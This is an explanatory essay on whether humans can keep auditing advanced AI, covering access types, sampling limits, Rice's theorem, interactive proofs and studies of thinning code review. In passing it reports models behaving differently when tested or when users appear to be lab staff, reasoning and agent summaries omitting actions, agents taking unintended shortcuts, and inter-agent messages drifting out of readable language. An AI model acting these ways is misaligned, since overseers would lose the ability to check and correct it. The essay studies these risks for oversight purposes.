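# Whether advanced AI will become too complex for humans to audit

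## What does it mean to audit an AI system, and how could that ability be lost?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, its outputs or its development to find out whether claims about them are true. These claims can range from "this AI-written software sorts patient records correctly" to "this model will not help a stranger build a weapon." In this broad sense, auditors include engineers who read AI-written code before using it, government institutes that test a model before its release, and outside evaluators whom a developer allows to examine its records.

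In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" more narrowly, for work by independent outsiders with deep access to non-public information. They divide this work into verification, or confirming a specific claim such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluation, or measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. They rate confidence in an audit on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible, so nobody has yet had part of the ability to audit AI systems.

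It is unclear whether people can keep even their current, partial ability to audit AI systems, largely because AI now does much of the work of developing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the leading developers, report that AI writes three quarters or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

### Trained weights in place of written rules

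A conventional program is a list of instructions that a person wrote. If a payroll program gets the tax wrong, a programmer can look for the line responsible and see what is wrong with it. To make the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, developers instead set up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, set the strength of the connections in the network. Nobody knows how to choose good values in advance. Developers therefore start with random values, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes, and have the network predict the next word in a vast quantity of text, trillions of times. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely.

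Developers then train the model further by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't, based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two more steps that matter to auditors. Many models now learn to write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers also connect models to tools such as a browser, a code editor or a memory store. A model that acts over many steps with such tools is called an agent, and a transcript is the record of what it wrote, did and received during one run.

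A language model relies on ordinary program code, and the core of that code is short. Karpathy introduces *microgpt*, a single file that trains and runs a small language model, with "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The file is about 200 lines long, according to *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026). A competent programmer could read it in an afternoon and learn how the weights get adjusted, but would still not know what the model will write, because that depends on the text it learns from. The same code produces one model when trained on a list of first names and a different one when trained on a list of chemical compounds.

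An AI model's behaviour is encoded in its weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. A person reading one per second would need close to 89,000 years to finish. A computer can list every weight and record how every component responds to a given input, but the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation", as Quanta Magazine puts it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

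*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) concludes that regulators cannot directly analyse AI systems or audit them against rules, because the systems' behaviour emerges from training rather than design. This seems right about the program code, and also about the weights if "directly" means reading the answer from them. The conclusion would be too strong if applied to auditing in general, because auditors can examine more than the code and weights.

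### What an auditor can examine

How much an auditor sees depends first on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access from white-box access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send queries and observe outputs, while white-box access includes the model's weights and internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's data, documents and internal findings.

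The most familiar thing to audit is a model's finished work, such as a legal memo, a data analysis, or a proof. Someone who knows the subject can check the work against the facts and determine whether it is right. But the auditor learns little about whether the next piece will be right, and nothing about what else the model did while producing this one.

Code that an AI wrote is a special case, easily confused with the code that trains the AI. It is in a language made for people to read, and a reviewer can also run it. But it often comes without an explanation of why it was written that way, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from the code whether an odd line is a mistake, a workaround or sabotage.

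Tests show how a model behaves on the cases the tester thought of. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because querying a model repeatedly is easy and partly because the results are bound to match its behaviour in practice. The second reason is less convincing now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models act differently depending on who the user appears to be. According to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average, but answers to apparent employees of AI laboratories tended to be more cautious. Harmful behaviour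 in a test is still good evidence that a model can cause harm, but a clean result is weaker evidence that it won't.

The chain of thought can reveal a mistake or a plan that does not appear in the final answer. But the text may not match the computation that produced the answer, and it may omit something relevant. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user, and that this is no longer visible in newer models. Transcripts are more reliable in one respect because they also record actions. If an agent deleted a file, a complete transcript includes the deletion even if the agent's summary omits it. But the transcript may not show why the agent deleted the file, and an auditor may have to search a very long log to find the deletion.

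Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. They can alter a single component and watch what changes, which gives better evidence of cause than observing the computations alone. But the results are often hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports cases where researchers had strong evidence that a concept was stored in one part of a model, yet could change the model's knowledge of it by editing another part. In other cases, when researchers switched off one component, others took over its function.

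Finally, auditors can examine the development process, including the training data and methods, the company's own test results, its incident reports and its staff. These sources show whether a company did what it claims, but they are much less useful for predicting how the resulting model will act. Large volumes of documents may also help less than expected. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving them nothing, and that they mainly need access to people.

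### Understanding and checking

People can check things they don't fully understand by following a procedure they have grounds to trust. Hardly anyone who uses a pocket calculator could explain its electronics, but a careful user checks it by estimating the size of the answer beforehand or by multiplying back after a division. A bridge inspector does not know the history of every bolt and probably had no part in the design. The inspector measures the cracks, compares them with limits that engineers have worked out, and closes the bridge if they are too wide. This kind of checking is different from comprehension, which is a person's ability to explain what a piece of work does and why, without asking an AI.

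In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) draws a philosophical distinction between two ways to justify belief in an algorithm's output. An internal justification shows how the algorithm's parts produced the output, while an external one shows that the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from the methods used to build the algorithm, the competence of the people who use it, and the scrutiny of a research community. Durán compares this with trust in a microscope, which rests on the laws of optics, what the researcher already knows, and colleagues who can reject an observation.

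A high score does not by itself justify believing a system's output, as an example from Durán shows. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some pattern in the original photos and had not merely memorised them. But nobody had grounds to believe that a person was a criminal because of their face. Durán adds that inspecting the network would not have provided such grounds, since it would only have revealed the facial measurements that led to the label. A defender of transparency could reply, as Durán allows in a note, that experts can compare those measurements with what they know about the subject. That reply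 seems fair, since an expert who saw that a verdict depended on the curve of a mouth would have had good reason to reject it. Understanding probably matters most where a procedure is unproven or a case is unlike earlier ones.

Auditors can still check an AI system without understanding how it works, though the procedures have a shorter track record than bridge inspection. Warwick Business School points out that people predict and explain one another's behaviour without inspecting the 100 billion or so neurons in each brain. But people have very long experience of other people, while developers replace their models within months. The test results above also suggest that a model, unlike a bridge, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

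### How the ability could be lost

Any loss of the ability to audit has to be measured against what auditors could do before, which never included knowing a whole system completely. No single person could read all of a large operating system or everything inside a big bank, so teams divided the work and reviewers read parts of it. Financial auditors sample transactions and offer "reasonable assurance", a term deliberately chosen to mean less than certainty.

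Bodkin and colleagues set a similarly modest standard in their proposal for comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to an auditor without an AI's help. Someone on the team must be able to explain each important aspect, but no one person has to explain them all. Staff would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry as a whole understands. The useful comparison is therefore between what teams and auditors can do now and what they could do before AI did so much of the work. Past practice also had flaws. Brundage and colleagues note that independent scrutiny of technologies such as cars and aircraft often began only after major disasters.

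Volume may be the first thing to push practice below that mark. Review capacity is the amount of AI output that the available people can examine properly in a given time, and agents can exceed it even with ordinary work. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to threaten oversight long before AI produces anything beyond expert understanding. High volume need not make oversight impossible, because auditors can check a random sample. If a share *f* of all pieces is faulty and auditors pick *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty piece is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, however many pieces there are in total. A 99% chance takes 17 audits when a quarter of the pieces are faulty, 90 when 5% are, and about 4,600 when one in a thousand is. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting a general decline in quality than at finding a rare but disastrous fault.

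This arithmetic holds only if the auditor can recognise a fault. Auditing can also fail because of difficulty, when a competent specialist with plenty of time still cannot tell correct work from incorrect work. Some theorists argue that this must happen as systems grow more capable, and others hope that computer-checked proofs will get around the problem.

Opacity concerns the mechanism, and "loss" is a slightly odd word for it, because nobody has ever been able to read a large neural network. But people can lose the option of doing without one as more work moves from readable programs to trained models. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from any limitation of the person examining the system. If so, better training for auditors would not remove it.

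A decline in skill, by contrast, is a change in the people who do the auditing. The worry goes back at least to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation can erode the abilities its overseers need. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The remark is evidence that his habits have changed, but it would take a test to show whether he could still read the code if it mattered.

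A capable auditor may also lack access, time or colleagues. Outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Chiodo told Krywko that if a role on the development team has no counterpart on the audit team, nobody can audit that role.

Each of these is open to evidence in both directions.

| Cause | What would count as evidence of loss | What would count against it |
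|---|---|---|
| Volume | People examine a falling share of AI output, and faults that an attentive reader would have caught reach users | Output grows, but reviewers working from samples still find planted faults at the old rate |
| Difficulty | Specialists with ample time approve wrong work about as often as right work | Specialists tell the two apart, or can split the work into steps that they are able to check |
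| Opacity | People rely on models more, while researchers who study the internals cannot predict behaviour in new situations | Researchers make such predictions in advance and they come true, or the internals reveal a flaw that tests missed |
| Decline of skill | After long use of AI, people check worse unaided than they did before, or than similar people who did not use it | Unaided performance holds steady |
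| Lack of access, time or staff | Auditors miss flaws that equally able auditors find with fuller access or more weeks | Extra access, time and staff turn up nothing more |

In practice, the reasons people lose the ability to audit a system are hard to tell apart. A reviewer who approves a thousand-line change without comment may lack time, practice or expertise, and the approval looks the same in every case. To find the cause, someone has to change one condition at a time, such as by giving the reviewer another week, bringing in a specialist or handing over the transcript. The cause matters because a company can choose to provide more time and access, but it cannot produce an explanation of a mechanism that nobody understands just by choosing to.

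## Does checking have to fall behind as AI systems grow more capable?

In 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that people are running out of time to understand AI. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they point out that AI systems now help design and refine other AI systems, and that each cycle can improve performance without adding to what people know about how the result works. They call this operational opacity, in which outcomes stay visible while the mechanisms get harder to explain. They also expect AI agents to communicate more with one another in ways that could drift from human language and reasoning, which they call interactional opacity. They conclude that people could lose the insight they need for meaningful oversight.

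The drift in communication is plausible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), citing Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, describes a trade-off in which compressed signals and shorthand help agents coordinate but are harder for people to read. A developer who cares mainly about efficiency will tend to accept the loss of readability.

But Horvitz and West do not present the loss as inevitable. They want AI systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations for people to examine, and agents to communicate in ways that people can follow. Partial understanding can still reveal a risk early, so they do not ask anyone to understand every line or parameter. Their warning is best read as a forecast of what happens if developers pursue performance alone. However, people would also have to check the explanations that an AI writes. Horvitz and West also worry that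 "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", and better explanations would not fix that.

In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the much stronger claim that advanced AI cannot be monitored, in the sense that no observer can accurately predict, for every input, which advanced capabilities it might show before they appear. He argues that models acquire abilities nobody programmed, and that these can stay unknown until someone happens to supply the input that brings them out. He adds that some complex systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that running them is the fastest way to find out what they will do, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being monitored. He also holds that more advanced agents can monitor less advanced ones but not the reverse. He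 concludes that nobody can reliably foresee some capabilities of advanced AI, and so nobody can guarantee that a large training run will be safe.

The conclusion about "some capabilities" is probably right. Yampolskiy considers the objection that seemingly sudden abilities already existed in weaker form in smaller models. He replies that this does not help with abilities nobody tests for, which seems fair. But an auditor usually has a narrower task than foreseeing every ability. To learn whether a model can play chess at master level, an auditor can have it play chess. Computational irreducibility does not prevent this, because a developer can run the model in isolation before releasing it, although the run covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

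Other parts of the argument are weaker. Yampolskiy writes that emergent properties cannot be detected in advance "by definition", but this does not establish how many of a model's abilities are emergent in that sense. He asserts the asymmetry between stronger and weaker agents without proving it, and there are simple exceptions, such as a beginner who could never beat a chess program but can still confirm that it has delivered checkmate. Yampolskiy also lists measures that remain possible, including complete logs, modular designs and AI systems that monitor one another, and expects them to reduce some of the risk.

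### Growth in volume

Checking could fall behind even if every piece of AI work were easy to understand. Suppose a software company produces 16,000 lines of code a day, and ten reviewers read all of it, at 1,600 lines each. If output doubles every six months, the company will produce 256,000 lines a day after two years, and the same ten people will read a sixteenth of it. Reading everything would take 160 reviewers at that point, and 2,560 after four years.

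The argument needs only two premises, that output grows at a compound rate and that review capacity grows more slowly. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, turns it into a theorem. Let *V* be the number of pieces that arrive for review in a period, *L* the time a proper review of one piece takes, and *C* the reviewers' available time. Reviewers can keep up only while *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. Suppose that the load, *V* × *L*, grows by a proportion *g* every year, while capacity grows each year by a fixed fraction *a* of its starting level. Load then overtakes capacity after *t* years, where

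(1 + *g*)ᵗ = *s*(1 + *at*)

and *s* is the ratio of capacity to load at the start. However large *s* and *a* are, this moment arrives, because compound growth eventually overtakes linear growth.

Hiring only delays overload if the load keeps growing. If load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. In the illustration above, where load quadruples every year, doubling capacity would delay it by six months, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load would delay it by only a little over two years. Slowing the growth of the load does much more, so Naito proposes a cap on how much material an institution admits for review. In a simulation with assumed figures, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone.

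The theorem holds only under conditions that Naito states. If capacity also grows at a compound rate, load overtakes it only by growing faster. Capacity might grow that way if AI systems did much of the reviewing and people had grounds to trust them. Naito also excludes work that can be checked mechanically and institutions that control how much work arrives. The argument fits patent offices, courts and academic journals, which anyone can flood with submissions. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

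An AI company is in a different position because it decides how many agents to run. If it insists on human review, its output has to slow to the pace of the reviewers. Anthropic, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, expects that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company could then accept the delay, but competition gives it a reason to review less carefully instead. Evidence from patent examination suggests that reviewers become less careful when they have less time. Naito reports that when a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents are less often valid. An outsider who counted only completed reviews would not notice this decline in quality.

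The usual reply to the argument from volume is that people do not have to read everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends limiting what a system can do without further authorisation and directing reviewers to the decisions with the greatest potential impact. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading some agent transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. It also suggests picking out runs that hit an error and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found an unintended shortcut.

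Choosing which answers to check by risk helps reviewers catch more errors. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared ways to select AI answers when reviewers had time for only a fifth of them. Random selection left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking the answers by a risk score, based on how consistent they were with their sources, reduced this to 60.5%. Reviewers saw about twice as many wrong answers for the same effort, but still missed most of them. Accounting for how far a reviewer could correct an error, and how much harm it would do, lowered the figure only to 60.0%, though it made a larger difference on a second measure.

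A risk score also reflects a guess about where faults are. A saboteur who knew the scores would put a fault where the score was low. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some cases by risk and others at random, partly because only the random cases show fairly whether things are getting better or worse.

### What a random sample can find

If a share *f* of items is faulty, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one faulty item is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is small, an auditor needs about 3/*f* checks to make that chance 95%. That is about 3,000 checks if one item in 1,000 is faulty, and about 3 million if one in a million is.

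Suppose the ten reviewers now read 16,000 lines a day, chosen at random from 256,000. If one line in 1,000 is faulty, they will read about 16 faulty lines a day, or about 320 in a month of 20 working days. That is enough to estimate the fault rate to within roughly a tenth and to notice if it doubles. But if a single line in one day's output sends customers' records to a stranger, the reviewers have only a one in sixteen chance of reading it, and they might not see what it does in isolation. Bodkin and colleagues avoid this second problem by auditing whole contributions, each of which may include hundreds of code changes, but this does not make rare faults easier to find.

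Finding no faults in a small sample can be falsely reassuring. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) examines how models behave when their tools fail at random. It reports 90 batches of up to 50 trials at the three lowest failure rates, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, with no tool failures. About 88 of the 90 batches would be expected to have none, so there were too few trials to learn anything about those rates, even though a graph of the results made the effect under study appear to vanish.

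The same limit applies to tests of AI models. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight published test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 questions. If a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 100, a tester needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%, and seven of the eight sets are that large. At a rate of one in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 prompts, more than any set contains, and at one in 100,000, 299,572. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would miss a one-in-1,000 fault 59% of the time. If a model passes all 520, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful answers is below about one in 174. Kaur argues that this bound is informative and that developers should report it instead of just saying that they saw no harmful answers.

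Even these figures assume that the prompts are independent and resemble real use. Test writers often produce many variants of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With 25 variants of each prompt and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur calculates that a test set is only as informative as one with about 29% as many independent prompts. Resemblance to real use matters more, because if the testers never wrote the kind of prompt that is dangerous, a clean result puts no limit on how often the model will do harm in practice.

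A tester can sometimes do better than sampling blindly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict failures before they occur. The researchers estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and track how the highest probabilities rise among rarer prompts. From 1,000 prompts they can forecast the worst case among 100,000. The forecasts depend on the choice of test prompts and assume that the rarest cases continue the trend of the less rare ones. A behaviour that appears only after one particular phrase would not show up in that trend.

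Testers can also search for a fault deliberately. Kaur compares random prompts with a skilled campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If one such campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 random prompts that don't trigger a one-in-1,000 fault. Kaur made up these success rates for illustration. Real testers would have to measure the first rate on a model they already knew to be unsafe and estimate the second for a model that is in fact safe, which Kaur considers harder. But the example shows that the sampling formula limits undirected checking much more than it limits checking in general.

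### Limits on any checker

Some argue that checking would fall short even with unlimited time and staff. Yampolskiy cites van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, who concluded that an observer cannot always tell, by inspecting and monitoring a robot's program, whether the robot will always obey a given set of formal rules.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is a similar result for programs in general. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property in their output and others lack it, such as printing a particular password, no checker can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If someone had a perfect password checker, they could use it to find out whether any program *P* stops. They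 would write a new program that runs *P*, discards *P*'s output, and then prints the password. The new program prints the password only if *P* stops, so the checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. A perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

The theorem is about a checker that must give an answer for every program. An auditor has only one program to examine, and it may be an easy one. For example, a one-line program that prints today's date clearly will not print the password. A checker may also refuse to decide. Compilers for many programming languages reject any program that they cannot confirm is free of certain errors, including some programs that would have worked. Programmers then rewrite their code until it passes. Similarly, engineers can build a system from the start so that the property they care about is easy to prove.

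Trained models fit the theorem rather badly. A typical language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, so it is certain to finish each piece. Someone could in principle record its response to every input up to a given length, but a model that recognises 100,000 different pieces of text has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten pieces, far too many for any computer to try. Researchers can sometimes get around this problem of size by proving something about a whole group of inputs at once. An agent that runs indefinitely and can write to an unlimited memory is closer to the general programs in Rice's proof. Cryptographic theory also allows a model to have hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find.

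### When checking is easier than producing

A weaker mind can sometimes check the work of a stronger one, as sudoku shows. Anyone can confirm in a few minutes that each row, column and box of a completed puzzle contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are still in place, even if finding the solution took an hour. The checker does not have to be good at sudoku or know how the solver worked, so the job is no harder when the solver is more capable.

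Computer scientists call the class of problems with this feature NP. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, such as a completed grid, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P consists of the problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some answers are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

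The advantage applies to "yes" answers. Showing that a large sudoku has no solution requires ruling out every way of completing it, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that always does this. Many claims about AI safety have the same form. An auditor can prove that a model can reveal a password by finding one prompt that makes it do so, whereas a developer who says that no prompt will is making a claim about every possible prompt.

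Interactive proofs can help with claims of this kind. In these proofs, a weak verifier asks a much stronger prover questions that depend partly on chance. For example, a friend might tell a colour-blind person that one of two balls is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore give the colour-blind person very strong evidence of a difference they cannot see.

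The method works for much harder questions. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that a verifier with limited time can check any answer that a computer could find with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer took. This includes the claim that a sudoku has no solution. The verifier turns the claim into a statement about polynomials, expressions such as *x*³ + 2*x*. A prover who makes a false claim has to supply a wrong polynomial to support it. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 10 can agree at no more than ten points. If the verifier picks one of a billion points at random, the wrong polynomial gives the right value there with a probability of at most one in 100 million. The verifier may not know the right value, so the prover has to defend the value its polynomial gives in another round, and the rounds continue until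 the verifier can calculate the last value alone. The verifier picks the points at random, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is very unlikely to get a false claim accepted.

These proofs show that a gap in ability is not enough to make checking impossible. They are about single claims, though, and Yampolskiy could rightly answer that he is concerned with an agent's behaviour and decisions. Anyone who argues that checking some kind of AI work is impossible still has to point to something about that work other than the gap in ability.

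These results depend on a precise question, which auditors often don't have. Claims such as "this legal advice is sound" and "this model is safe" lack the exact rules of a sudoku, so somebody has to translate them into exact terms first, and the translation may leave out something important. The prover also has to take part and be able to support the claim, but a model may produce a correct answer without having a proof of it.

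The results also assume a verifier who follows the rules. The colour-blind person must toss the coin fairly, keep the balls out of sight and reject the claim after a wrong answer. A mirror behind them would make the test worthless. Human reviewers get tired, skip steps and sometimes let a confident speaker talk them out of an objection. Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, remove this weakness for claims that people can state formally. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, is an attempt to extend some of this advantage to other claims, but a good argument for the wrong side may still persuade the judge.

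## Can people still review the code that AI writes?

Programmers had a routine for checking one another's code long before AI systems began to write it. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove, usually with a short explanation. At least one colleague reads the request, comments on particular lines, and either asks for changes or approves it. After approval, someone merges the change into the program. Thompson's *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* describes this modern form of code review as lightweight and informal, and credits the code-hosting site GitHub with making it popular.

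Reviewers look for bugs, but they also learn how the program works. A reviewer who understands a change can repair it when its author is away, or object that it solves the wrong problem. Bodkin and colleagues call review "fundamentally a comprehension activity" and cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, in which reviewers reported that their main difficulty was understanding the change. Code review is therefore a good place to look for early signs that people are becoming less able to understand AI's work, especially since GitHub keeps a dated record of reviewers' comments.

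### More code and fewer comments

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues published an analysis of pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. It covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter, and compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI involvement by traces that coding tools leave, such as a line stating that Claude Code generated the change. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests carried such a trace. The true share involving AI must be higher, because many tools leave no trace.

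Among 337 regular contributors, median output rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines of code a quarter to about 17,700. Contributors without any detected AI use also more than doubled their output, which suggests that some of them were using AI too.

Reviewers now leave fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024, they left 3.96 comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.82 on changes without detected AI use (46% of the earlier rate) and 1.44 on AI-assisted changes (36%). But they were still about as likely to review a change at all. Throughout the period, at least one person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use.

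The fall in comments per line exaggerates the loss of attention, because changes have become longer. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Comments per change fell by about a quarter, and comments per line by more than half. Some of the extra lines may need little scrutiny, since the count includes tool-generated files and files copied from other projects.

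The number of comments is also an imperfect measure of attention. Better code needs fewer comments, and an automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and write nothing, or skim it and leave ten remarks about spacing. Bodkin and colleagues treat a falling comment rate as a reason to investigate, not as proof that understanding has declined. Still, longer changes give a reviewer more to ask about, so fewer comments on each probably means less attention unless the code has improved a lot.

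People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. But the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active core contributors instead of their number of pull requests. With that weighting, the two review rates in June 2026 were 78.1% and 78.2%. This is probably because a few projects merge many AI-assisted changes with little review, while reviewers elsewhere treat AI-assisted code much like any other code.

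Human review fell most among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. By then the accounts produced 15% of all merged changes and nearly two fifths of those that nobody had reviewed. But much of this decline reflects a change in which projects the data covers. In projects active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026. The researchers also did not examine what the changes contained or whether AI wrote them, so some may have been routine updates that nobody would have read closely in 2024 either.

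### One company that doubled its output

Commercial developers may face more pressure to produce code than open-source contributors do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month.

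Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention and the company used automation for most of the remaining review.

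Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly, when it should have risen if thinner review had let many more bugs through. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is merely hard to maintain.

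The decline seems to be due more to the volume of code than to its difficulty. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written ones and took about 20% longer over them. Reviewers approved AI code too easily because there was far more code than they could read carefully, not because they couldn't understand it.

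This study and the one by Bodkin and colleagues mainly show how much reviewing people do. Planting faults in AI-written code to see whether reviewers catch them would tell us much more about whether people can still review this code, but neither study did that.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer's workload depends more on the amount of code than on its author's productivity.

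Anthropic warns about a review bottleneck in the same document, and writes elsewhere in it that "human code review has become a new bottleneck". One employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was on the third step of a ladder of AI adoption "and pushing toward 4". According to Bodkin and colleagues, people on the third step manage development by exception and rely on automatic reviews. On the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

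Staff at OpenAI give similar accounts. Selsam, the researcher who barely looks at raw code, also wrote that people in research are losing the skill and the desire to take real responsibility for work that models drive. A colleague who posts as roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's model to read what another wrote, and added, "i think even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". A headline on the news site Hvylya attributes to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the view that nobody really edits code any more. This is a weaker claim, because people can read code they don't edit.

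A few striking remarks cannot show how common the habit is, and AI companies have a commercial reason to emphasise how much their models do. The published figures don't show how common it is either. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, but this doesn't show how closely they read it. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. On Anthropic's scale, "led" means that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person could do this without understanding the result.

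### How many faults are there to catch?

How risky it is to approve code quickly depends partly on how often the code is faulty. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks, with no improvement in newer or larger models. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe, who examined 7,703 files on GitHub that developers had attributed to AI and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. The rate depends heavily on which code researchers choose and what they count.

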